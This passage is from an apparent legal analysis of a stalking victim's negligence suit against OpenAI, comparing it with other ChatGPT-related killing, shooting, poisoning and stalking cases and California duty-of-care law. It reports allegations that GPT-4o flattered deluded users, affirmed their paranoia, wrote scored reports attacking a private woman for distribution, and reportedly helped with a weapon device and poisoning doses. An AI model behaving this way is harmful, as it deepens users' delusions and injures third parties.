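- to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police;
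- to direct distressed users to help in their own area;
- to get better at catching people who open new accounts after a ban;
- to review periodically the thresholds at which its software detects possible violence.

OpenAI made the promise about new accounts after its existing system for finding such people missed the attacker's second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public.

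None of these promises covers reports from victims. The promise about new accounts wouldn't have applied to Doe's ex-partner, because OpenAI had withdrawn his ban and he didn't need a new account. The looser criteria could have made a difference if OpenAI was already using them in November and someone had read his conversations. O'Leary wrote only that the change came "several months" before her letter.

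On 5 March, Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon had also asked Altman to have OpenAI recheck every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. A worldwide recheck would have included the user's August flag. The user was in custody by then, but Doe might have learned what was in his account before the court ordered his release.

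In its April 2026 post, OpenAI stated the test as an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" and kept the more flexible criteria. It also said that staff investigate the most serious cases in more depth and assess the risk using structured criteria, which the post doesn't list.

The police can also approach OpenAI themselves. Under a policy that took effect on 1 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gives governments user data in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Police investigating Doe's stalker could have used this policy to get the chat logs, but Doe couldn't, because it doesn't cover requests from people involved in civil lawsuits.

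Few agencies had used the emergency route by the time of her report. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 requests in the first half of 2026. The low disclosure rate in 2025 could mean that OpenAI was strict or that most requests were poor.

### A similar case that OpenAI did report

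By the spring of 2026, OpenAI was reporting at least some men who threatened their ex-girlfriends to law enforcement. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a USA Today article, describes a 25-year-old in Florida who began talking to ChatGPT about a breakup in March. He soon threatened rape, murder and suicide, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI.

In May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. A deputy who read them found repeated rehearsal and planning, not vague venting. Officers then checked on the woman, who told them he had been pestering her through calls, texts and social media, and she had kept screenshots. Officers arrested him that month, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, in return for eight years' probation and no felony conviction on his record.

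This man's case resembles Doe's, but he typed his plan into ChatGPT, so OpenAI could find it without hearing from his ex-girlfriend. In April, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether Doe's ex-partner had typed anything comparable. If he made his threats only in voicemails and texts, scanning his ChatGPT conversations for plans of violence could have missed them, and Doe's email was the company's best chance of learning that he was stalking her.

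The Florida case also shows that police may receive only half of a conversation. The deputy had the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a lawyer in Brazil has complained of the same problem. His client, a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son, spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. The lawyer denies his client's guilt and says investigators got only the farmer's side of the conversation. The missing replies could show whether the chatbot encouraged a user or tried to stop him, which is also the main question about GPT-4o in Doe's lawsuit.

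### The changes of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by country or type of threat. It also didn't say how many referrals led to arrests. The number is therefore little help in judging whether OpenAI now reports too many people or too few, or how many cases involved stalking.

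OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. It has not committed to including a breakdown of referrals. For cases like Doe's, it would be more useful to know how many reports came from non-users, how long OpenAI took to answer them, and what share led to action.

The company also announced that ChatGPT could end conversations in which someone appears fixated on violence. It may temporarily pause an account after several such conversations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). OpenAI took no intermediate step of this kind with this user in August or November. But a pause would require the software to recognise violence in what he typed, and the known reports on Doe attack her honesty and mental health without threatening to hurt her.

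## Other people harmed by someone else's use of ChatGPT

Other plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over someone else's use of ChatGPT, blaming the chatbot for a killing in Connecticut, mass shootings in Florida and British Columbia, and an alleged poisoning in North Carolina. Most of them suffered worse harm than Doe, but none is known to have warned OpenAI beforehand.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at the home they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco Superior Court on 11 December 2025. It was the first wrongful-death suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025).

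Soelberg's delusions resembled those of Doe's ex-partner. He believed that his mother was monitoring him, that a printer in the house was a surveillance device, and that she and a friend had tried to drug him through his car's vents. The estate alleges that ChatGPT agreed with all this and told him, "They're not just watching you. They're terrified of what happens if you succeed." Doe's complaint alleges that GPT-4o similarly told her ex-partner that he was "being watched and warned".

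There is much better evidence of what ChatGPT said to Soelberg, because he posted several hours of videos in which he scrolls through his conversations. In them, ChatGPT tells him he isn't mentally ill and that people are conspiring against him. Doe's ex-partner may have misreported what ChatGPT told him, but the "level 10 in sanity" score is easier to believe because ChatGPT gave another deluded man the same kind of reassurance.

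The two complaints are weaker support for each other because one law firm makes the same argument in both. Jay Edelson, whose firm represents Doe, is also the estate's lead lawyer, and both complaints allege that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from challenging false premises and that Altman rushed GPT-4o's launch.

None of the public conversations discusses killing Adams, and her estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest. The estate has so far argued that ChatGPT led her son to see her as an enemy, not that it helped him plan an attack. Doe makes much the same argument about herself. But Adams didn't know what ChatGPT was telling her son, so she couldn't have complained to OpenAI.

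OpenAI responded to the estate's suit with almost the same words about distress and clinicians that it used four months later, in April, about Doe's suit. That part of the April statement was therefore stock text, not an answer to her allegations.

The estate's suit is now part of coordinated proceedings with other chatbot cases in California's state courts. Soelberg's own estate has sued in federal court, blaming ChatGPT for his suicide.

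### Two mass shootings

A gunman attacked Florida State University in Tallahassee on 17 April 2025. Reese Gourley, who was injured, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court in August 2026, as Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. A woman whose husband died in the attack has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it.

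OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss one woman's suit over the FSU shooting. Its defence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, is that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plans and that the law didn't require it to alert anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow has told a federal court that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield OpenAI.

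OpenAI would find it harder to argue against Doe that it could not have known, because she had emailed the company about the harassment and it had replied. It could still say that it didn't foresee the death threats.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting is closer to Doe's case. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June after human review but had not told the police, and she had opened another. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted them, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

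Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported that 30 more plaintiffs joined the litigation in September, bringing it to 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation. The Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that the province also intended to join. The province has since sued.

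The plaintiffs filed in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes dozens of motions in which the company argues that the cases belong in British Columbia, because the witnesses and records are there and the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun rules and schools.

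That argument is reasonable for the shooting itself but weaker for the allegation that OpenAI should have called the police in June 2025, because the people who know why it didn't are its own staff. OpenAI can't use the argument against Doe, because she lives in San Francisco and sued there.

The plaintiffs are suing over what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar as well as OpenAI's failure to call the police. Mother Jones, an American magazine, cited unnamed sources who said the chatbot called an ammunition device she had made "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. If that is accurate, ChatGPT gave her practical help with a weapon, something nobody has alleged in Doe's case.

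### The alleged poisoning of James Gates

James Gates, a cybersecurity professional from Charlotte, North Carolina, became severely ill in July 2025 after having sodas and energy drinks at home. He recovered and later found a note in his wife's handwriting that listed prescription drugs, marked some of them "lethal" and included a reminder to "log out of ChatGPT".

WCJM 100.9 The Bull's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) reports that police found syringes, medical droppers, capsule-filling kits and evidence that the wife had used ChatGPT to research lethal drug combinations. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder and food contamination but dropped the case in April 2026 because they could not prove an "overt act" and investigators lacked preserved physical evidence and medical records. She now faces no charges.

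Gates sued OpenAI and Altman on 5 November 2026, listing nine causes of action, according to the Hindustan Times' *She didn’t act alone* (2026). His case is in the same court as Doe's and was still at an early stage in December. OpenAI responded that it had banned the user and cooperated with the police.

Like Doe, Gates alleges that ChatGPT took his partner's side against him. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* summarises his claim that it fuelled his wife's delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce. ChatGPT had no way to verify whether he was abusive, so some sympathy for a frightened wife would have been reasonable. But he also alleges that it worked out doses and suggested how to hide a poisoning, which would be indefensible even if her fears were justified.

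Gates also has his wife's chat logs, while Doe didn't have her ex-partner's when she sued. A civil court requires less certainty than a criminal one, but Gates still has to show that he was probably poisoned, and the evidence was too thin for prosecutors. Doe, by contrast, has copies of the reports and messages her ex-partner sent.

### The stalking evidence

The best-documented stalking case is a criminal prosecution in which OpenAI is not a defendant. On 2 December 2025, a federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted Brett Dadig, 31, who made a podcast about his search for a wife, on 14 counts. The indictment covers 11 women from Pennsylvania, Ohio, Florida, Iowa and New York. In *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, alleged that he turned up at their homes and workplaces,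 tried to get some of them fired, and posted their pictures and private details online. He also violated two women's protection orders.

According to Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says*, Dadig used ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend". It allegedly encouraged him to keep making the podcast despite his "haters" and to visit more gyms to find women.

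The account of this encouragement apparently comes from Dadig himself. Ward reports in *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* that he "claimed" ChatGPT had encouraged him. Doe's case has the same weakness, since much of the evidence about ChatGPT's replies comes from the user's emails. Telling a podcaster to ignore his haters is ordinary encouragement if he had told ChatGPT nothing about the podcast, but much worse if he had told it that he was threatening women.

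Dadig pleaded guilty to 11 counts on 19 March 2026. The plea establishes that he stalked these women, but not that ChatGPT caused or worsened his behaviour, because none of the charges depended on that. His lawyer told the court that Dadig had been severely mentally ill at the time. TribLive reports a diagnosis of bipolar disorder and three hospital stays that autumn, so illness could explain much of his behaviour, as it could for Doe's ex-partner.

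In October 2026 a judge sentenced Dadig to nearly four years in prison and called his conduct "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable", according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026). The sentencing guidelines had recommended 41 to 51 months.

Futurism's count is broader but harder to interpret. In her article on Doe's suit, Dupré writes that as of February 2026, the site had identified at least ten cases in which ChatGPT or another chatbot reinforced someone's fixation on another person. The results included domestic abuse, harassment and stalking.

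Futurism's journalists found these cases through their own reporting, not by randomly sampling stalking victims. Dupré's article doesn't describe how they searched or what they required before counting a case. A site that often writes about chatbots and delusions is more likely to hear from people who already suspect a chatbot was involved than from victims who don't know their stalker used one.

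If the reporting is accurate, these ten cases show that Doe's allegations are not unique. They don't show how common the problem is, and the true number could be far higher because most victims never speak to a journalist. They also don't show that chatbots increase stalking, because some of ChatGPT's users would stalk someone whatever it told them. Some of the cases involve other companies' chatbots, so the ten can't all be counted as OpenAI's failures.

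Organisations that help stalking victims could easily collect better figures by asking everyone who contacts them whether the stalker used a chatbot, how they know, and whether he used it to write messages, plan, or talk about his feelings. The answers would miss stalkers who hid their use, but they would show what share of the people contacting these organisations report it. Repeating the questions each year would show whether that share was growing.

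To learn whether chatbots make stalking worse, researchers would need the stalkers' conversations with the chatbot and the dates of the harassment. If a stalker's messages to his victim became more frequent or more threatening soon after a chatbot endorsed his grievance, that would be some evidence that the chatbot contributed. The evidence would be stronger if the same thing happened in many cases and didn't happen after the chatbot disagreed with the stalker.

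### How Doe's case differs

The table covers what OpenAI knew and what happened to the victims. "None known" means that no public account mentions any, though there may have been some.

| Case | Did OpenAI flag the account? | Did a person review it? | Could OpenAI have identified a victim? | Did a victim warn OpenAI? | Was anyone physically injured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doe | Yes, over weapons | Alleged | Yes, reports named her | Yes | No |
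| Adams | None known | None known | Probably, his mother | No | Yes, killed |
| Florida State | None known | None known | Unknown | None known | Yes, killed and injured |
| Tumbler Ridge | Yes, eight months before | Yes | Unknown | None known | Yes, eight killed |
| Gates | Banned, date unclear | Unknown | Probably, her husband | None known | Alleged |

Human review is only alleged in Doe's case, although Dupré, citing TechCrunch, reports it without that caveat.

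Doe is the only plaintiff here who says she warned OpenAI herself, and most victims couldn't have. Adams didn't know what ChatGPT was telling her son, and Gates found his wife's note only after he had fallen ill. Doe knew because her ex-partner had kept her informed.

Doe emailed OpenAI a warning and the company replied, so she can prove what it knew more easily than the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases can. They have to argue that reviewers should have recognised a threat in the shooter's conversations, and OpenAI can answer that it saw no credible and imminent plan.

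The email's timing also poses a problem for her lawyers. ChatGPT's contribution is clearest in the psychological reports, and several of the known reports date from the summer, before she wrote to OpenAI. After she wrote, her ex-partner mostly left voicemails and sent texts, for which he hardly needed ChatGPT. The email is therefore most useful as evidence of a warning about the later harassment, where ChatGPT's role is weakest. This would be less of a problem if the chat logs showed that he went on using ChatGPT against her after 13 November.

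The lack of physical injury is the main weakness in Doe's case. A death is easy to establish and clearly serious, but Doe has to prove panic, lost work and a damaged reputation, then separate the harm caused by the documents ChatGPT generated from that caused by her ex-partner's threats. Courts are also more cautious about compensating distress alone, partly because so many people could claim it.

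Doe's case is stronger than the Adams case on one point. The Adams estate alleges that ChatGPT's replies influenced Adams's son, who then decided to kill her. In Doe's case, her ex-partner allegedly sent text generated by ChatGPT to her colleagues, clients and family. He chose to send it, but the text itself could have damaged her reputation as soon as they read it.

### What the courts have decided

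In the rulings reported in these cases by 5 December 2026, judges decided where a case should proceed and whether the public could read the evidence. None of those rulings decides whether OpenAI is liable to people hurt by its users.

On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, the federal suit over Soelberg's suicide. OpenAI had relied on the Supreme Court's 1976 *Colorado River* doctrine, which allows a federal court to defer to a substantially similar state case, but only in exceptional circumstances. Seeborg found "substantial doubt" that the state case over Adams's death would resolve everything in the federal one. He also wrote that the defendants "repeatedly misstate the law" by suggesting that federal courts must defer.

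Seeborg did not decide whether GPT-4o was defective, whether OpenAI was negligent, or whether ChatGPT contributed to either death. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) slightly overstates the ruling's effect by saying it ensures that a federal court will weigh key questions about AI companies' liability for what users do, because OpenAI could still win on other grounds first. The plaintiff is the user's own estate, so a win for the estate would not establish that OpenAI owes anything to someone like Doe.

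Seeborg noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and that OpenAI's knowledge of self-harm might differ from its knowledge of harm to others. For Doe, this means that suicide cases such as the Raine family's are limited evidence that OpenAI knew users might harm other people. Adams's death, about three months before Doe's report, is more relevant, but Doe would have to show that OpenAI had heard about it by then.

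A federal judge sent the State of Florida's consumer-protection suit against OpenAI and Altman back to state court, in a ruling reported in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling settled only which court should hear the case, which Florida brought separately from the shooting victims' suits.

In the newest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all of Van Rootselaar's chat logs secret and ordered their release on 8 December. She held that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed public access, especially as the press had already published many of the conversations. Conversations about making explosives and other weapons will stay sealed for now, and the two sides have 14 days to meet about a narrower proposal for them.

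OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the ongoing police investigation. But according to CP24, neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT.

Doe can cite that finding if OpenAI relies on the same statute, although a federal trial judge's ruling doesn't bind a state court. Corley stressed that in more than a month, no person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. But Doe's ex-partner, unlike Van Rootselaar, is alive and could object to the release of his conversations. Doe might not want them published either, since they probably contain the same private details about her that he sent to her colleagues.

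## Negligence: whether OpenAI owed a duty to a woman who was not its user

Doe accuses OpenAI of carelessness in three of her six claims: negligence, negligent entrustment and negligent failure to warn. All three require that OpenAI owed her a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care. In California, a judge decides whether that duty exists, so OpenAI could defeat these claims without explaining to a jury why it restored the account.

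Doe doesn't need a contract with OpenAI to sue it for negligence, just as a pedestrian doesn't need one to sue a driver. Her difficulty is that her ex-partner, not OpenAI, chose to harass her.

### What she has to prove

In her request for the emergency order, Doe lists the elements of negligence as a duty, a breach of that duty, an injury that the breach caused, and damages. The table adds simplified elements for the other two claims and the facts Edelson PC alleges in the complaint.

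| Claim | What Doe must prove | Facts she alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI owed her a duty of care | It controlled ChatGPT and could foresee that some users would target other people |
| | It breached the duty | It designed GPT-4o to validate delusions, restored the account and did not properly investigate her report |
| | The breach caused her injury | The replies deepened his fixation, and his restored access let the harassment escalate |
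| | She suffered damage | Severe distress, a damaged reputation and harm to her career |
| Negligent entrustment | OpenAI supplied something to a person it knew, or should have known, was likely to misuse it | It gave him back ChatGPT after the weapons flag and let him keep it after her report |
| | His misuse harmed her | He sent out the reports and the encoded threat |
| Negligent failure to warn | OpenAI knew, or should have known, of a danger that others would not recognise | It knew that GPT-4o flattered users and missed signs of delusion |
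| | A reasonable company would have warned | It warned neither the public nor Doe |
| | The missing warning caused her injury | A warning would have allowed "earlier detection, intervention, and mitigation" |

### The rule about strangers

California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. But someone who watches one stranger attack another has no legal duty to step in. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a person or organisation that didn't create a danger generally has no duty to protect others from it.

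Doe alleges both an act by OpenAI's product, GPT-4o, which wrote reports attacking her, and a failure to act by OpenAI, which took no action on her email. Restoring her ex-partner's account is harder to classify. Her lawyers treat it as an act, but OpenAI can reply that it only undid the ban, leaving Doe no worse off than if it had never banned him.

Doe's side of that argument is stronger. A seller loses control of a hammer once the customer takes it home, but OpenAI's computers generated every reply the user received, including those after 29 August. OpenAI was also more than a bystander, because ChatGPT wrote material that he used against Doe.

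### Creating the danger

A defendant who helps create a danger can owe a duty even if somebody else does the harm. Doe relies on *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001), in which an officer ordered a driver to stop in the centre strip of a freeway and a pickup truck then hit the stationary car. The officer's order had left the people in the car exposed to careless drivers. The court held that the duty of care includes not exposing people to unreasonable risk from a third person's "reasonably foreseeable conduct".

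*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), which her application doesn't cite, is closer to her case because the danger came from words. A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to listeners who could find a disc jockey as he drove around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station had never told anyone to speed, but its contest gave listeners a reason to, and the court upheld the verdict against it.

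Later courts have read *Weirum* narrowly. In *Melton v. Boustred* (2010), a man advertised an open party on MySpace, and strangers beat and stabbed three of the guests. In a 2022 case against Uber, men posing as its drivers abducted and assaulted three women. The appeal courts found no duty in either case because the party and the ride service could both work without anybody committing a crime, whereas the radio contest in *Weirum* rewarded whoever drove fastest.

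OpenAI will probably also cite *Modisette v. Apple* (2018). A driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-call app, crashed and killed a five-year-old girl, and her parents argued that Apple should have locked the app at driving speeds. The court held that Apple owed them no duty and that the app's design was too remotely connected to the crash.

Under these cases, Doe's strongest argument concerns the reports. A report that attacks a private person's honesty and scores it has few uses except to discredit her, and ChatGPT ended one report by offering a version "for distribution". The voicemails are much less closely connected to anything ChatGPT is known to have written. Doe can also distinguish *Modisette*, because Apple knew nothing about that driver, while OpenAI had the user's name, his emails and a complaint from his victim.

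### Tarasoff and the special relationships

The duty to protect can also come from a special relationship with either the victim or the dangerous person. The best-known example began in 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. Campus police briefly detained him and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, who was abroad, and he killed her after she returned.

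In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient seriously endangers someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The state legislature later narrowed the rule, and a therapist is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police about the threat.

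In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI denies that developing ChatGPT gives it a therapist's special duty to warn, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). That position is reasonable, because a therapist chooses patients, examines them and is trained to judge danger, while OpenAI has more than a billion users and its employees will never know anything about most of them.

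Doe might also fail the therapist's test if a court applied it. The quoted parts of her November report mention no threat of violence, and when she sued she didn't know whether the user had typed one into ChatGPT. It would not matter that the warning came from Doe rather than the user. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), the court of appeal held that a father's warning to his son's therapist could trigger the duty, but that father had reported his son's threat to hurt someone.

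Others besides therapists can have this kind of duty. In *Brown*, three athletes sued over sexual abuse by their taekwondo coach. The court of appeal allowed their claim against USA Taekwondo, the sport's national body, which registered coaches and could bar them from competitions. The court rejected their claim against the US Olympic Committee, which had less direct control over the coach. The Supreme Court upheld that result.

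Doe's best special-relationship argument is probably that OpenAI's power to ban an account resembles USA Taekwondo's power to ban a coach. The resemblance is limited because the coach needed his registration to work with athletes at competitions, whereas Doe's ex-partner already had her phone number and email address. A ban would have ended ChatGPT's help with his writing, but he could still have contacted her.

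### Would a duty for AI companies make people safer?

Existing scholarship gives some reason to doubt it. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law-journal site, describes how plaintiffs are applying familiar doctrines, including negligence and product liability, to the new problem of dangerous conversations with language models. The evidence on duties to warn comes from therapy.

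In *The Tarasoff Decisions* (1976), the psychiatrist and law professor Alan Stone objected to the original Tarasoff decision. He argued that patients who feared exposure would confide less or avoid treatment, leaving the public less safe. The economist Griffin Edwards later tested this idea in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) by comparing homicide rates in American states that adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times. He estimated that mandatory duties increased homicides by 5 per cent.

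Applying that figure to chatbots would be a mistake. States differ in many ways that affect homicide, and a violent man who stops confiding in a therapist loses treatment, while one who stops confiding in a chatbot that agrees with him may lose nothing useful. But some people tell ChatGPT about violent thoughts because they want help, and they might stop if they expected the police to come.

Over-reporting is the more serious objection. If a company can be sued for staying silent but seldom for calling the police, it is safest reporting almost everyone. In the worked example of a weapons classifier, about 99 of every 100 flagged users were harmless. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) similarly argues that most people who contemplate suicide never become mass shooters, and that someone who asks what would follow a campus shooting may simply be afraid of one.

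A narrower duty would be enough for Doe. A court could require OpenAI to take reasonable care once an identifiable victim reports an identifiable account. OpenAI wouldn't have to scan more private conversations or automatically call the police, and it could meet the duty by suspending the account while someone investigated. Her lawyers go further and allege that OpenAI should have notified everyone the user named as a target.

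### A promise of help

A person with no duty to help someone can take on that duty by promising to help. In *Morgan v. County of Yuba* (1964), a sheriff's office had promised to tell a woman before it released a prisoner who had threatened her life. It released him without telling her, and he killed her. The court allowed a negligence claim because she could have protected herself if she hadn't been relying on the promise.

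The facts of *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009) are closer to Doe's. Cecilia Barnes's ex-boyfriend had posted fake dating profiles of her with nude photographs, and strange men were contacting her at work. A Yahoo executive promised to personally take Barnes's request to the department responsible and said it would deal with the problem. Nothing happened for about two months. A federal appeals court held that Section 230, the US statute on online services' liability for other people's content, barred her negligence claim. But it held that she could try to enforce the promise much as she would a contract.

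OpenAI's reply to Doe was vaguer, unless the full email contains the promise of "appropriate action" that the complaint's introduction quotes.

She would also have to show that she relied on the reply, for example by delaying a call to the police or an application for a protective order. The complaint doesn't allege this. She could add it if it is true, but the first voicemail her lawyers cite after the report came only a day after OpenAI's reply, so the promise had little time to change what she did.

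### The Rowland factors

Even when a duty would otherwise exist, a court can limit or reject it for policy reasons by weighing the seven factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). Under *Brown*, these factors can't create a duty to protect where no other rule supplies one.

Judges apply the factors to a whole category of cases, and much depends on how they define that category. OpenAI would want to define the duty as one to protect the public from all its users, while Doe should define it as a duty to respond with reasonable care when a victim reports a particular user.

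Courts usually treat the foreseeability of the harm as the most important factor. The harm was foreseeable by 14 November, because Doe had described it. On 29 August, only someone who had opened the reports about her, or other conversations naming her, could have foreseen it.

Certainty of injury also favours Doe. Death threats cause distress, and she has sworn to panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. The damage to her career is less certain, since her declaration includes no statement from an employer or client.

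Courts then ask how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to the injury. ChatGPT wrote the reports, which makes the connection close. The connection to the voicemails is loose, because the user alone decided to threaten her and needed only a telephone to do it.

Moral blame usually requires something worse than an honest mistake. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge suits allege that OpenAI's safety team urged managers to notify the authorities and that the managers only closed the account (Michigan Public, 2026). Doe alleges no comparable internal warnings. OpenAI's failure to act on her email is more blameworthy than restoring her ex-partner's account, which may have been a sincere attempt to correct a false alarm.

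A duty could help prevent future harm. OpenAI has little commercial reason to respond to people who aren't its customers, and the possibility of paying damages would give it one.

Doe argues that deactivating one account "costs OpenAI nothing". That is nearly true of one account, but the duty would cover every similar report. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court agreed that workers could foreseeably take COVID-19 home, but refused to make employers liable to workers' families because the burden on businesses and courts would be too great. OpenAI could make the same argument about monitoring all its users. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the Tumbler Ridge complaints allege OpenAI stayed silent partly to avoid having to contact the police each time its staff spotted a user who seemed dangerous. Reviewing reports from named victims would be a much smaller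 job than monitoring every user.

The last factor is the availability and cost of insurance. Doe's filings don't discuss it, and it is unlikely to decide the question of duty for a company with annual revenue of about $50 billion.

The factors favour a duty from November onwards if a judge adopts the narrow category, but the burden of imposing a duty would probably rule it out under the broad one.

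### OpenAI's arguments in the shooting cases

The clearest guide to OpenAI's defence is its September 2026 motion in a case over the Florida State University shooting. According to Law360, the company argues that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have prevented it. It may also dispute causation, since even a timely warning might not have stopped the shooter.

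Some of the Florida facts are worse for OpenAI than Doe's. State authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given the shooter information about guns, ammunition, and when and where to find the most victims (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Orlando Weekly reports that the estate of Tiru Chabba, who died in the attack, has filed a suit alleging that the shooter used ChatGPT as his "co-conspirator". Reason quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's response that ChatGPT gave factual replies with information available across public sources on the internet.

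That answer doesn't fit the reports on Doe. ChatGPT produced new accusations about a private person, including a score of 26 per cent for her integrity that no public source contained, and the text itself was part of the harm.

The cases also differ in what OpenAI knew. Another Florida State plaintiff, Elizabeth Mall, alleges in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) that ChatGPT failed to flag, restrict or report the shooter. OpenAI did flag Doe's ex-partner and later heard from Doe, so she doesn't have to prove that it should have inferred a hidden plan from scattered questions.

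California law requires a defendant to foresee only the general kind of harm, not its exact form. That would weaken any argument OpenAI could make that it expected further insulting documents but not death threats. Stalkers often move from unwanted messages to threats, and Doe had warned that her ex-partner was becoming "more extreme and unpredictable".

In the Tumbler Ridge motion, according to 凤凰网, OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's relevant requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. These figures are good evidence that the safeguards often worked. If anyone was counting the refusals, the figures also make it harder to argue that nothing about the account looked unusual. Comparable counts for Doe's ex-partner would be useful, especially for requests that named Doe.

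Rulings in these cases may not settle the California question. A federal judge in Florida will probably apply that state's negligence law, and OpenAI calls the disputes "significant issues of British Columbia law" in the Tumbler Ridge motions that Weichel describes. A San Francisco judge could find the rulings persuasive but wouldn't have to follow them.

### Lending a car, restoring an account

Suppose a man lends his car to a friend he knows often drives drunk, and the friend hits a cyclist. The friend is liable for his driving. The lender is also liable, for negligent entrustment, because he gave the car to someone he had good reason to think would misuse it.

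A supplier can't ignore what it knows about a customer, but it doesn't always have to investigate him. In *Flores v. Enterprise Rent-A-Car* (2010), the plaintiffs argued that a rental company should have searched a customer's driving record electronically before giving him a car. The court held that the company had no duty to do so once it had checked his licence as the law required.

It is doubtful whether anyone can "entrust" an online account. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, applies the rule to a "chattel", meaning a movable object, and limits liability to physical harm. ChatGPT is a service, and Doe alleges no physical injury. In the application, her lawyers rely on ordinary negligence and don't address either objection.

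The objection about physical objects is the less convincing of the two. An account resembles a rented car that the owner can stop by remote control. Unlike someone who has sold a car, OpenAI could have ended the danger from its own product at any time, so leaving the account open is easier to criticise. But a banned customer can still use a rival chatbot or try to open another account.

A third person's warning can help a plaintiff, as it did in the Missouri case *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016). A mother had phoned a gun shop and begged it not to sell a weapon to her severely mentally ill daughter. Two days later the shop sold the daughter a gun, and she killed her father with it. The state's Supreme Court allowed a claim for negligent entrustment. The shop had a specific warning about a named customer, as OpenAI did in November. But a gun is dangerous in a way that makes its misuse easy to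 predict, and the death was unquestionably physical harm.

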